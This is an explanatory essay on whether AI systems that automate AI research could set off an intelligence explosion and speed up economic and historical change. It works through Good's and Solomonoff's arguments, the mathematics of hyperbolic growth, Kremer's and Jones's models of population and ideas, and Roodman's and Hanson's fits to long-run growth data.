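# How AI research that speeds itself up could change the pace of economic and historical change

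## What it means for AI progress to set the pace of history

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers work mostly at a computer, where they write code, design training methods, run experiments and read the results. AI systems can now do part of this work and so help build better AI systems, which can then do more of it. Since the 1960s, some scientists have argued that this feedback loop could make AI improve faster and faster, and that science, the economy and ordinary life would speed up along with it.

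Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think preliminary evidence suggests that one is possible. Their coauthors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are trying to automate AI R&D.

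### The chain of claims

The argument that AI progress could set the pace of history is really several claims in a row:

1. AI systems improve AI research.
2. This raises the amount of AI progress per calendar year, and perhaps keeps raising it.
3. Faster AI progress speeds up technology in general, and with it economic output.
4. Transformative outcomes (changes in production, power or ways of life comparable to the Industrial Revolution) therefore arrive sooner.
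5. People and institutions have less time to react.

Each claim can be true while the next is false, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for all of them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on the subject for often conflating the existence of a feedback loop, the full automation of research, and what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

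Even if AI did all AI research, progress might not keep accelerating. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, a growing number of AI systems doing research may only keep progress steady, or may not manage even that. Feedback loops are also common in technology. Chan and colleagues point out, for example, that better computer chips run better chip-design software. AI might differ from other technologies in how large a share of the work on each new generation the previous one can do. Using a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop is strengthening but is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself.

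AI progress could also speed up without the rest of technology following, depending partly on what "AI progress" measures. Algorithms may become more efficient at an accelerating rate while the systems' abilities do not accelerate, for instance because those abilities are near a ceiling. Or the abilities may improve quickly only in a narrow area, such as optimising code, and have little effect on the wider economy. Computer chess is an older example, though a less decisive one than it looks because it depends on the scale used. According to a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the playing strength of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms behind them grew exponentially. Chess strength is usually given in Elo points, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%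 of the time. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, so steady growth in Elo points is exponential growth in the odds.

Chan and colleagues concede that even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

The date an advance arrives depends on when a speed-up begins as well as on how large it is. Suppose a cure for some disease is twenty years away at today's pace. If medical research became ten times faster today, the cure would arrive in two years. If the speed-up began only after fifteen years, the remaining five years of work would take six months, and the cure would arrive four and a half years early. If the work had to end with a five-year trial that nobody could shorten, the cure would take at least five years, however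 fast the laboratory research became.

An early arrival leaves less time to react unless the reaction speeds up too. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could accelerate both attack and defence in computer security. They expect a mismatch in biology, because AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to people one at a time.

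### Calendar time and the pace multiplier

All five claims depend on the difference between calendar time and the amount of progress made in that time. A useful measure is the pace multiplier, the number of years' worth of progress, at today's speed, that happen in one calendar year. A multiplier of 1 is today's pace, and at a multiplier of 10, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates what would happen if the whole economy changed ten times as fast. Electrification in Britain and the United States, which lasted from about 1880 to 1950, would have taken seven years. The change from the first commercial mobile phone, which went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000, to some 3.5 billion smartphone users by 2021 would have taken four years. World output, which now doubles every 20 to 30 years,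 would double every two or three, growing by about 30% a year, the level that Davidson calls explosive growth.

Any pace multiplier describes a particular kind of progress. AI software could improve ten times as fast as it does today while medicine advanced twice as fast and house-building no faster. Even in Davidson's scenario, fundamental physics might advance no faster than it does now, as long as faster progress in other fields kept the average up.

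If AI made research ten times faster and the multiplier then stayed at ten, the world would get a very large one-off speed-up. The more dramatic forecasts depend on the multiplier continuing to rise.

### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

The doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double, makes the difference easy to see. In exponential growth the quantity A grows in proportion to its own size:

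dA/dt = kA

The percentage rate is constant, and so is the doubling time. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is the super-exponential case in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level:

dA/dt = kAᵖ, with p greater than 1

The simplest version has p = 2. Whenever A doubles, its growth rate doubles as well, and the next doubling takes half as long.

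All three kinds of growth in the table start with a doubling time of two years. In the middle column, the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on.

| Years taken by | Exponential | Super-exponential, no singularity | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd doubling | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd doubling | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
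| 4th doubling | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5th doubling | 2 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| First ten doublings together | 20 | 5.9 | 3.996 |
| All further doublings included | no limit | no limit | 4 |

In the hyperbolic column, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The level is inversely proportional to the time remaining, rising from 1 with four years left to 2 with two years left and 4 with one year left. It reaches infinity at the four-year mark, which mathematicians call a singularity. The pace multiplier, based on doublings per year, rises from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, while in the exponential column it stays at 1.

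The philosopher Toby Ord drew attention to the middle column. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can outrun every exponential and still never reach a singularity, because its doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. Economists' usual formula, the one with the power p, hides this possibility: in that formula everything faster than exponential ends in a singularity. (Ord adds that a real feedback loop goes round in steps, so that a singularity also requires the time per step, the generation time, to shrink towards zero.)

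Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes a real quantity will go to infinity. The formula must stop describing the world by the date of the singularity, when its value would become infinite. That alone is no reason to reject the formula, since exponential growth cannot continue forever either and still describes the early spread of a population very well. A hyperbola that fits for only a few years could cover an enormous range of capabilities.

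The word "singularity" also has looser uses, and Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, distinguishes them. It traces one to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1958 recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology". That progress seemed to be approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. This use of the word concerns the pace of history directly and involves no formula.

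### Good's intelligence explosion

The feedback argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. An early version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), imagines building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, then, for a little more money, that of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had, with "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. An editor's note at the end of the essay questions the step from AI to rapid scientific progress, because some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

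The famous statement came three years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He now forecast that, more probably than not, somebody would build one within the twentieth century and it would transform society in an unimaginable way, according to extracts on the website organism.earth.

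The date was wrong, but the conditional argument (if such a machine is built, an explosion follows) doesn't depend on it. A more serious problem is that the argument establishes only that each machine is better than the last, not how much better. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more capable, which designs one 5% more capable, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer and the sequence never ends, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more capable than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make a general version of this objection, arguing that Good's explosion may not follow if there are diminishing returns or a bottleneck (a necessary input that improves slowly and limits the whole process).

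The argument for an intelligence explosion does not establish how quickly one would happen. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the design cycle gets shorter, and notes that either could in principle happen without the other.

### Solomonoff's halving argument

Ray Solomonoff, another early AI researcher, supplied the clock in 1985. In its simplest form the argument goes like this. Computers double in speed with every two years of research. While humans do the research, two years of research take two calendar years. Now let AI researchers as good as the human ones take over, running on the computers that they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and

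2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

because each term covers half of the distance still left to four. This is the hyperbolic column of the table. Four years after AI matches human researchers, the formula gives infinite speed.

The compact version owes its wording to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose 1996 text Chalmers quotes; Ord retells Solomonoff in much the same way. The model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is more cautious. It concerns the number of AI researchers that money can buy, and it starts from a cost of computing that halves every four years. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

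dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac, with a = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173

According to the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, computing gets cheaper in proportion to the number of researchers. With c held at 1, the cost halves every four years as before; with an artificial community as large as the human one, it halves every two. Together the equations give

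dc/dt = (a/2)(c² − 1) + R

Once c is large the squared term dominates, and growth is hyperbolic with p = 2.

How soon the singularity comes depends heavily on spending. Solomonoff calculated that it would take 4.62 years if a year's spending were enough, at the starting price, to buy computing equal to the whole human computer science community. At a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and at a hundredth, 21.51. He favoured the middle case. Ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would have cost about $100 billion in 1985 and, at the prevailing rate of improvement, $100 million forty years later. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about eleven years. He didn't take the infinity literally, because such results, he wrote, usually indicate that the equations have broken down. He predicted only a scientific community at least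 100 times as large as the human one.

Solomonoff worried about the effect on everybody else. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers. He asked his readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. That is a pace multiplier of 100 for science as a whole, and it assumes that a hundred times as many researchers make a hundred times as much progress. New technologies had usually come in slowly enough for people to adjust, and he thought people had handled nuclear energy badly even with many years to consider it.

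### What the four-year sum assumes

Hanson (1996) made an early objection to the halving argument in the mailing-list message *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, arguing that computer power is not the same as smartness. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) himself backed away from treating the argument as a forecast. He called it an illustration of positive feedback and agreed that nothing justified assuming the doubling would continue forever. He also thought it left out much that could speed up progress, above all increases in intelligence rather than speed.

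The sum comes to four years only if the problems never get harder, so that every doubling takes the same two years of research. Ord points out that Moore's law, the long-run trend of exponentially improving computer chips, has needed more and more labour to keep it going. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the series becomes 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … and adds up to eight years. If each takes twice as much, the researchers' doubled speed only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential. If each takes more than twice as much, progress slows down.

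It also includes no fixed delays. Suppose the first doubling takes 21 months of thinking and three months of manufacturing, and faster computers shorten only the thinking. Ten doublings then take about six years. After that, the pace levels off near one doubling every three months, which is extremely fast, but growth is then exponential and never reaches a singularity.

The simple version also assumes that progress needs no other input, such as extra money, factories, energy or experiments. Solomonoff's own model does include spending. *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers can work only with computers from 1998. The next generation of chips would come more slowly, but progress wouldn't drop to anywhere near its 1998 rate, because chip design depends on more than computing. AIs doing research would gain more from faster computers than human engineers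 do, since their own thinking would speed up, but they would still have to wait for whatever doesn't run on a computer.

Physics also rules out infinite speed, as Chalmers accepts, but he argues that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. This limit affects the timing much less than harder problems or fixed delays do. In the hyperbolic column, a thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, which are complete after 3.996 of the four years.

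## How people and ideas fed each other's growth

Economists who study growth over thousands of years use a feedback loop similar to Solomonoff's, but with people in place of computers. More people have more ideas, such as a better plough or a new way to store grain, and those ideas raise output. Where most families live close to subsistence, extra output keeps more children alive, and some of those children grow up to have ideas of their own.

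The loop depends on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, which economists call nonrivalry. Charles Jones points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) that a million office workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Likewise, a society with twice as many people needs twice as much grain, but it doesn't need to invent the plough twice. If it also has twice as many inventors, everyone can use all of their ideas.

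### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives the loop's effect on growth in a few lines. Let Y be output, A the level of technology and N the population, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·N^α, with α between 0 and 1

Because α is less than 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is

Y/N = A/N^(1−α)

which falls as the population grows and rises as technology improves.

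The next step comes from Thomas Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above some subsistence level ȳ, and shrinks when income is below it. Kremer simplifies by letting population adjust at once, so that income is always ȳ. Setting A/N^(1−α) equal to ȳ and solving for N gives

N = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology therefore increases the population without making people richer. The quantity 1−α is the share of output that goes to land, which Kremer generously puts at about a third. The exponent is then 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

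Last come the ideas. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, and each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. If g is research productivity per person, then

(dA/dt)/A = gN

Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

(dN/dt)/N = [g/(1−α)]·N

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so growth is hyperbolic, as in Solomonoff's argument. Kremer's estimates of world population roughly follow this pattern until about 1960, although the earliest are inferred from archaeology.

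The Malthusian step agrees with what economists believe about most of history. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes thousands of years in which living standards seem to have risen very little, despite better technology and a far larger population. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, state the underlying hypothesis that before industrialisation, better technology made people richer only for a while.

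The step from more people to more inventions is more open to doubt. Crowding makes people poorer, and poorer people may be less likely to invent. Kremer calculates that a sudden increase in population would slow technological progress only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. In his model the problem disappears over the long run, because population grows as technology improves, which keeps income constant.

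The model applies to the whole group of people among whom ideas can spread, so it doesn't imply that populous countries should grow faster than small ones. Belgium has far fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer, because Belgians use technology that people all over the world invented.

### Regions that the sea cut off

World population figures alone can't show that people caused the acceleration, because technology might have sped up on its own, with each idea making the next one easier, regardless of population size. Kremer finds that this explanation fits the long-run figures only if technology improves about eight times as fast once it has doubled. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such speedup. The explanation could still hold if the relationship changed recently, so Kremer looked for places where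 populations differed and ideas couldn't travel between them.

Around 10,000 BC, as the last ice age ended, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small, nearby Flinders Island. If all of these regions began with similar technology and the same population density, then in Kremer's model technology advances faster in the larger ones because they have more people. If technology instead accelerates regardless of population, land area should make no difference.

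| Region | Land area (km²) | People per km² around 1500, estimated | People per km² around 1500, from Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | not calculated |

When Columbus restored contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars. The mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and a way of making fire. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. The ranking of the four inhabited regions by technology matches their ranking by size. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the probability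 of this match occurring by chance is one in 24, or one in 120 if Flinders Island is included.

These odds overstate the evidence because the calculation treats every order as equally likely unless population matters. A large continent has more species worth domesticating and a wider range of climates, either of which could put it ahead. Five regions are too few to separate those advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The simple model also can't explain why the Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, because in that model technology never goes backwards.

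The last column of the table rests on what Kremer calls "heroic assumptions": equally good land everywhere, the same date of separation, and a starting density of 0.031 people per square kilometre. He chose the value of g/(1−α) that matches the Old World's density. The predictions for Australia and Tasmania then fit well, mostly because their densities barely change from the starting figure. The predicted density for the Americas is more than six times too low. Kremer can raise it to about 0.2 by assuming a larger population at the start and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

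The fitted value is also about six times the one his world population figures suggest, and it implies that the Old World's population would have become infinite around 1570. The ranking of the regions is decent evidence that larger populations found more ideas, but the numbers provide little evidence of how strong the effect was.

### Why the loop broke

In the simple model, population keeps up with technology no matter how fast technology improves. Real populations can only grow so fast, so once technology outpaces them, income per person starts to rise. Kremer's fuller model allows for this.

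Higher incomes at first meant more surviving children, but above a certain level they meant fewer. By speeding up growth, the loop between people and ideas eventually made people rich enough that they stopped having ever more children. Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. Kremer lists several explanations from other economists for why richer people have fewer children: parents give up more pay for the time they spend raising them, women's time in particular gains value, and parents and children spend more on education.

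*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) dates the break to about 1880. Since 1900, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year, with no sign of speeding up. Models based on the loop imply that acceleration should stop at about that time, although one episode is a weak test of them. World population growth peaked later, at about 2% a year in the 1960s. According to Jones's 2022 review, women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average in 2015–2020, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population constant.

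Population kept growing after 1880, and the number of researchers grew much faster. If economic growth were proportional to the number of inventors, it should have kept rising through the twentieth century.

### The ideas equation

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, made this point against the growth models of the time, in which a larger research effort meant permanently faster growth. The record of the industrialised economies didn't agree. Jones proposed a modified model, whose central rule is now the usual ideas equation:

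dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people do research at the same time. If they often duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

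(dA/dt)/A = δ·L^λ/A^β

If β is zero, past discoveries don't slow the growth rate. If λ is also 1 and everybody counts as a researcher, the equation is Kremer's. If β is above zero, each 1% improvement takes more research than the last. At β = 3, for example, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to an eighth, with the number of researchers held constant.

Steady growth is still possible if the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n. The top of the fraction, L^λ, then grows at the rate λn, while the bottom, A^β, grows at β times the growth rate of technology. The growth rate stays constant only when the two match:

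β × (growth rate of A) = λn, so the growth rate of A is λn/β

If technology grows faster than this rate, the fraction's denominator grows faster than its numerator and technology's growth rate falls, whereas slower growth makes the rate rise. With λ = 1, β = 3 and the number of researchers increasing by 3% a year, technology's growth rate settles at 1% a year.

Long-run growth therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. A one-off increase in L speeds up growth only temporarily, and how long the effect lasts depends on β. If such an increase lifts the growth rate from 1% to 2%, the calculations in Jones's 2022 review show half of the extra growth gone after 14 years when β is 3, and after about 200 years when β is 0.2.

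The same review applies this reasoning to the United States, where income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Jones roughly estimates that population growth accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of that. Most of the rest comes from more schooling, a rising share of people in research, higher employment and a better match of people to jobs, none of which can keep rising forever. If nothing replaced them, growth would eventually fall to about 0.3% a year. If the number of researchers shrank along with the population, the stock of ideas would level off and living standards would stagnate.

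More human researchers would help, since fewer than 10 million of the world's roughly 7 billion people do research. But Jones estimates that even a sevenfold increase in their number would not quite double income per person in the long run.

### How much harder ideas have become

The argument now depends on β. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with the progress it produced across industries, products and firms. Nearly everywhere, effort had risen substantially while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. The best-known case is Moore's law. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip in about two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

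Surprisingly, chip density is one of the mildest cases. It doubled more than twenty times over the period, so an 18-fold rise in effort means each doubling took only about 15% more research than the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3 if λ is 1, and for corn and soybeans it is around 6 or 7. The blog Nintil reports that Boeing and Hünermund (2020) used the same method outside the United States and also found ideas getting harder to find.

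In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator wonders why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Adding 1% to a very productive economy is a bigger absolute step than adding 1% to a poor one, so it may be unsurprising that it takes more work. This is a fair point for chips, because with β at 0.2, a given number of researchers makes larger absolute improvements as technology advances, though not in proportion to its level. It doesn't explain the figure for the whole economy, where β is above 1 and even equal absolute improvements get harder.

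All these estimates also depend on who counts as a researcher. Jones suspects that official figures leave out a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm.

The old loop could accelerate even as ideas got harder to find, because each improvement fed so many extra people. In Kremer's general version, the growth rate of the population N is proportional to N raised to the power λ − β(1−α), and the loop speeds up as long as this power is above zero. With λ = 1 and a land share (1−α) of a third, β has to be below 3, which is about the modern estimate for the whole economy. If capital also grows along with output and land's share is only a tenth, β only has to be below 10.

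### What AI would have to replace

Since the demographic transition, extra output hasn't produced extra researchers. Davidson reasons that if AI systems could do researchers' work, extra output could pay for more chips, data centres and electricity, and so for more AI researchers. Ideas would then raise output, output would fund more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. Davidson argues that because the old loop between people and ideas produced super-exponential growth, we should by default expect the new one to do so too.

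I.J. Good's version needed each machine to design a better one, but this one would work with a fixed design, provided that people could keep building more copies of it and the copies could do the research. AI researchers might also multiply much faster than human ones, who take more than twenty years to raise and train.

The precedent is weaker evidence of how strong the new loop would be. Growth accelerated in the past because each improvement in technology fed enough additional people to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The new loop would need each improvement to fund enough additional AI research to do the same, and the history of farming populations doesn't show whether it would. People would also have to keep spending the extra output on AI, and they might choose not to, just as rich families chose to have fewer children when they could have afforded more.

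The inference also holds only if AI can closely substitute for human researchers and, in Davidson's version, for human workers in producing output as well. Being a useful tool isn't enough. Microscopes, computers, DNA sequencing machines and the internet have all automated parts of research, as Jones notes, yet growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year. One explanation he discusses is that the tasks left to people are essential, so they limit the pace of research. Suppose machines did nine-tenths of research work instantly, while people still did the last tenth at their usual speed. Research would become ten times faster, but any further speedup would again require more people.

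## What the historical growth record shows, and how far it can be trusted

The world economy grows much faster today than it did in ancient times. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings perhaps took thousands of years, as David Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). Researchers disagree about how growth sped up in between. If the loop between people and ideas was the main cause, growth should have accelerated more or less continuously for as long as the loop lasted. Growth could also have held at a few distinct rates, jumping from one to the next. Forecasters have used both accounts to predict another acceleration.

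### A date for infinite population

In 1960 the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete for food. People can communicate, however, so the three researchers guessed that a larger human population might cooperate better and grow faster. They fitted this formula:

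N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here N is world population and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. The typical error was about 7%. The exponent is almost exactly 1, so each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. The formula gives an infinite population when τ reaches zero. They set that date, probably not in full seriousness, at Friday 13 November 2026.

They did argue that the estimate was good. They wrote that, with the formula and the evidence available in each ruler's time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They claimed that their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years.

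The growth rate of world population peaked in 1968, eight years after the article came out, and has since halved, according to Roodman's plain-language account for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Yet population did not fall behind the formula's curve until around 2000, as the physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* shows. Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 piece in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the curve in 1994.

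In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula predicted, and it stayed above the predicted level for a long time. Anyone who compared only the number of people with the curve would have missed for a quarter of a century that growth had stopped accelerating. By 1994 the formula implied growth of 3% a year, well above the highest rate ever reached. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion people, about 25 times the real number.

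### Roodman's curve for world output

Roodman applied the same idea to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, on the grounds that output is a better guide than population to how much innovation a society can manage. His basic equation is

g = s·y^B

where y is world output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. (B has nothing to do with the β of the ideas equation.) Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is above zero. For the years from 10,000 BCE to 2019 he estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

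With B at 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. If output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, the next doubling would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and all the doublings after 2019 would together take about 41 years.

History is less regular than that. A plague, for example, leaves fewer people to have ideas, which delays whatever would have come next, but the usual way of fitting a curve treats it as a temporary departure from the curve. Roodman therefore adds a random shock at every moment and lets each shock affect all later growth, using mathematics that economists had developed for pricing financial options. He also includes a small constant rate of loss, because societies sometimes forget things and what they build wears out.

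He then generated alternative histories by computer, each starting from the world output of 10,000 BCE. In one of the first twenty, output reached infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 such histories.

In the fitted model, starting from the output of 2019, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The median date for reaching it is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers only the uncertainty in estimating the model's median date, assuming the equation is right.

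There are good reasons to doubt that. When the model is fitted only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions. Output was also surprisingly high in 1870 and 1913, given the data before each date, and has been surprisingly low since 1990. These surprises come in runs, during the Industrial Revolution and in the present, the two periods that matter most for a forecast. If the equation were right, they would be scattered at random.

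Roodman's smooth line through the data to 2047 implies growth of about 6.4% a year in 2019 and output doubling again by about 2028. Actual growth averaged about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019.

The date of the singularity also depends heavily on the choice of data. One alternative is the output series of the economic historian Brad De Long, who estimated early incomes differently. Another is population data. *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2013) describes how a nearly hyperbolic curve fitted 1,500 years of population growth up to 1900.

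| Fitted or reported by | Data | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Taagepera | Population, 1,500 years up to 1900 | around 2000 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, year 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2000, De Long's figures | 2022 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2000, his own figures | 2031 |
| Roodman | Output, 10,000 BCE to 2019, his own figures | 2047 |
| Roodman | Output, 1 million BCE to 2019, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
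| Roodman | Output, 1 million BCE to 2019, one figure per year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Roodman | Population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2175 |

Adding the years 2001 to 2019 to the same output series moved the projected singularity from 2031 to 2047, so it came only three years closer over those 19 years.

### Hanson's separate eras

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides much the same history into three long periods of ordinary exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. A new way of growing begins as a tiny part of the economy, expands at its own faster rate, and eventually becomes large enough that the whole economy grows at that rate. One possible reason it didn't start sooner is that it needs an economy above some minimum size or density, or a particular technology.

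Hanson fits the record in two ways. The simpler one adds exponential curves together, as if the old and new economies grew side by side without affecting each other. It needs four curves, one of which (with a doubling time of 58 years) seems to be there only because industry took over more gradually than a simple sum allows. Hanson prefers a version with three curves, in which an old and a new economy can compete with or assist one another. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so that transition was sharp. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better tools, so the later transition was slow. These are the figures in his draft of May 2000:

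| | Four curves added | Three interacting curves |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed transition | 58 years | none |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Possible doubling times of the next era | about 2½ weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

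The last row comes from assuming that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. In the preferred version, the farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy doubled about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson gets a third ratio from animal brains. Their maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared, and the hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a next doubling time of one to two and a half weeks.

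Hanson dates the jump in a similar way, by assuming that each era lasts for about the same number of doublings of output. If he adds four growth curves together, the industrial era would end in 1963, 2032 or 2066, or in 2162 if it lasted as many doublings as the growth of brains did. If he uses three interacting curves, it would end in 1976 or 1996. Both years had passed when he wrote, and in this three-curve version the industrial part of the economy doesn't become the larger part until 2020.

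The range of one to two and a half weeks looks more precise than it is. Suppose Hanson is right that each speed-up is a random draw from one fixed distribution, and that brains belong in the series. The next speed-up is then equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four, so it has only an even chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the past three. Hanson admits that brains are not directly comparable with world output. Without them, there are only two past speed-ups and the chance drops to one in three. None of this helps predict whether another jump will happen.

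His two versions fit the past almost equally well, yet one allows a next doubling time of four years and the other rules out anything above a few weeks. They also differ on current growth. In the version with three curves, the world economy is speeding up from a doubling time of about 15 years towards 6.3 years, but in Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

Hanson's curves fit the past more closely than a single hyperbola, which has an average error of 10% on his data and reaches infinity in 2004. But the comparison is unfair because each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three, and more adjustable numbers nearly always give a closer fit.

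Hanson is more careful about the forecast in the paper's final version, from December 2000. He concludes in the abstract that the record ["weakly suggests"](Hanson) a new era within the next century.

### What the figures before 1800 rest on

Hardly anyone counted people before modern times, let alone what they produced. For population before 1900, Roodman relies largely on the estimates of Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who worked from ancient censuses and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Defending their early figures, they wrote, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because scholars have copied and adjusted each other's numbers.

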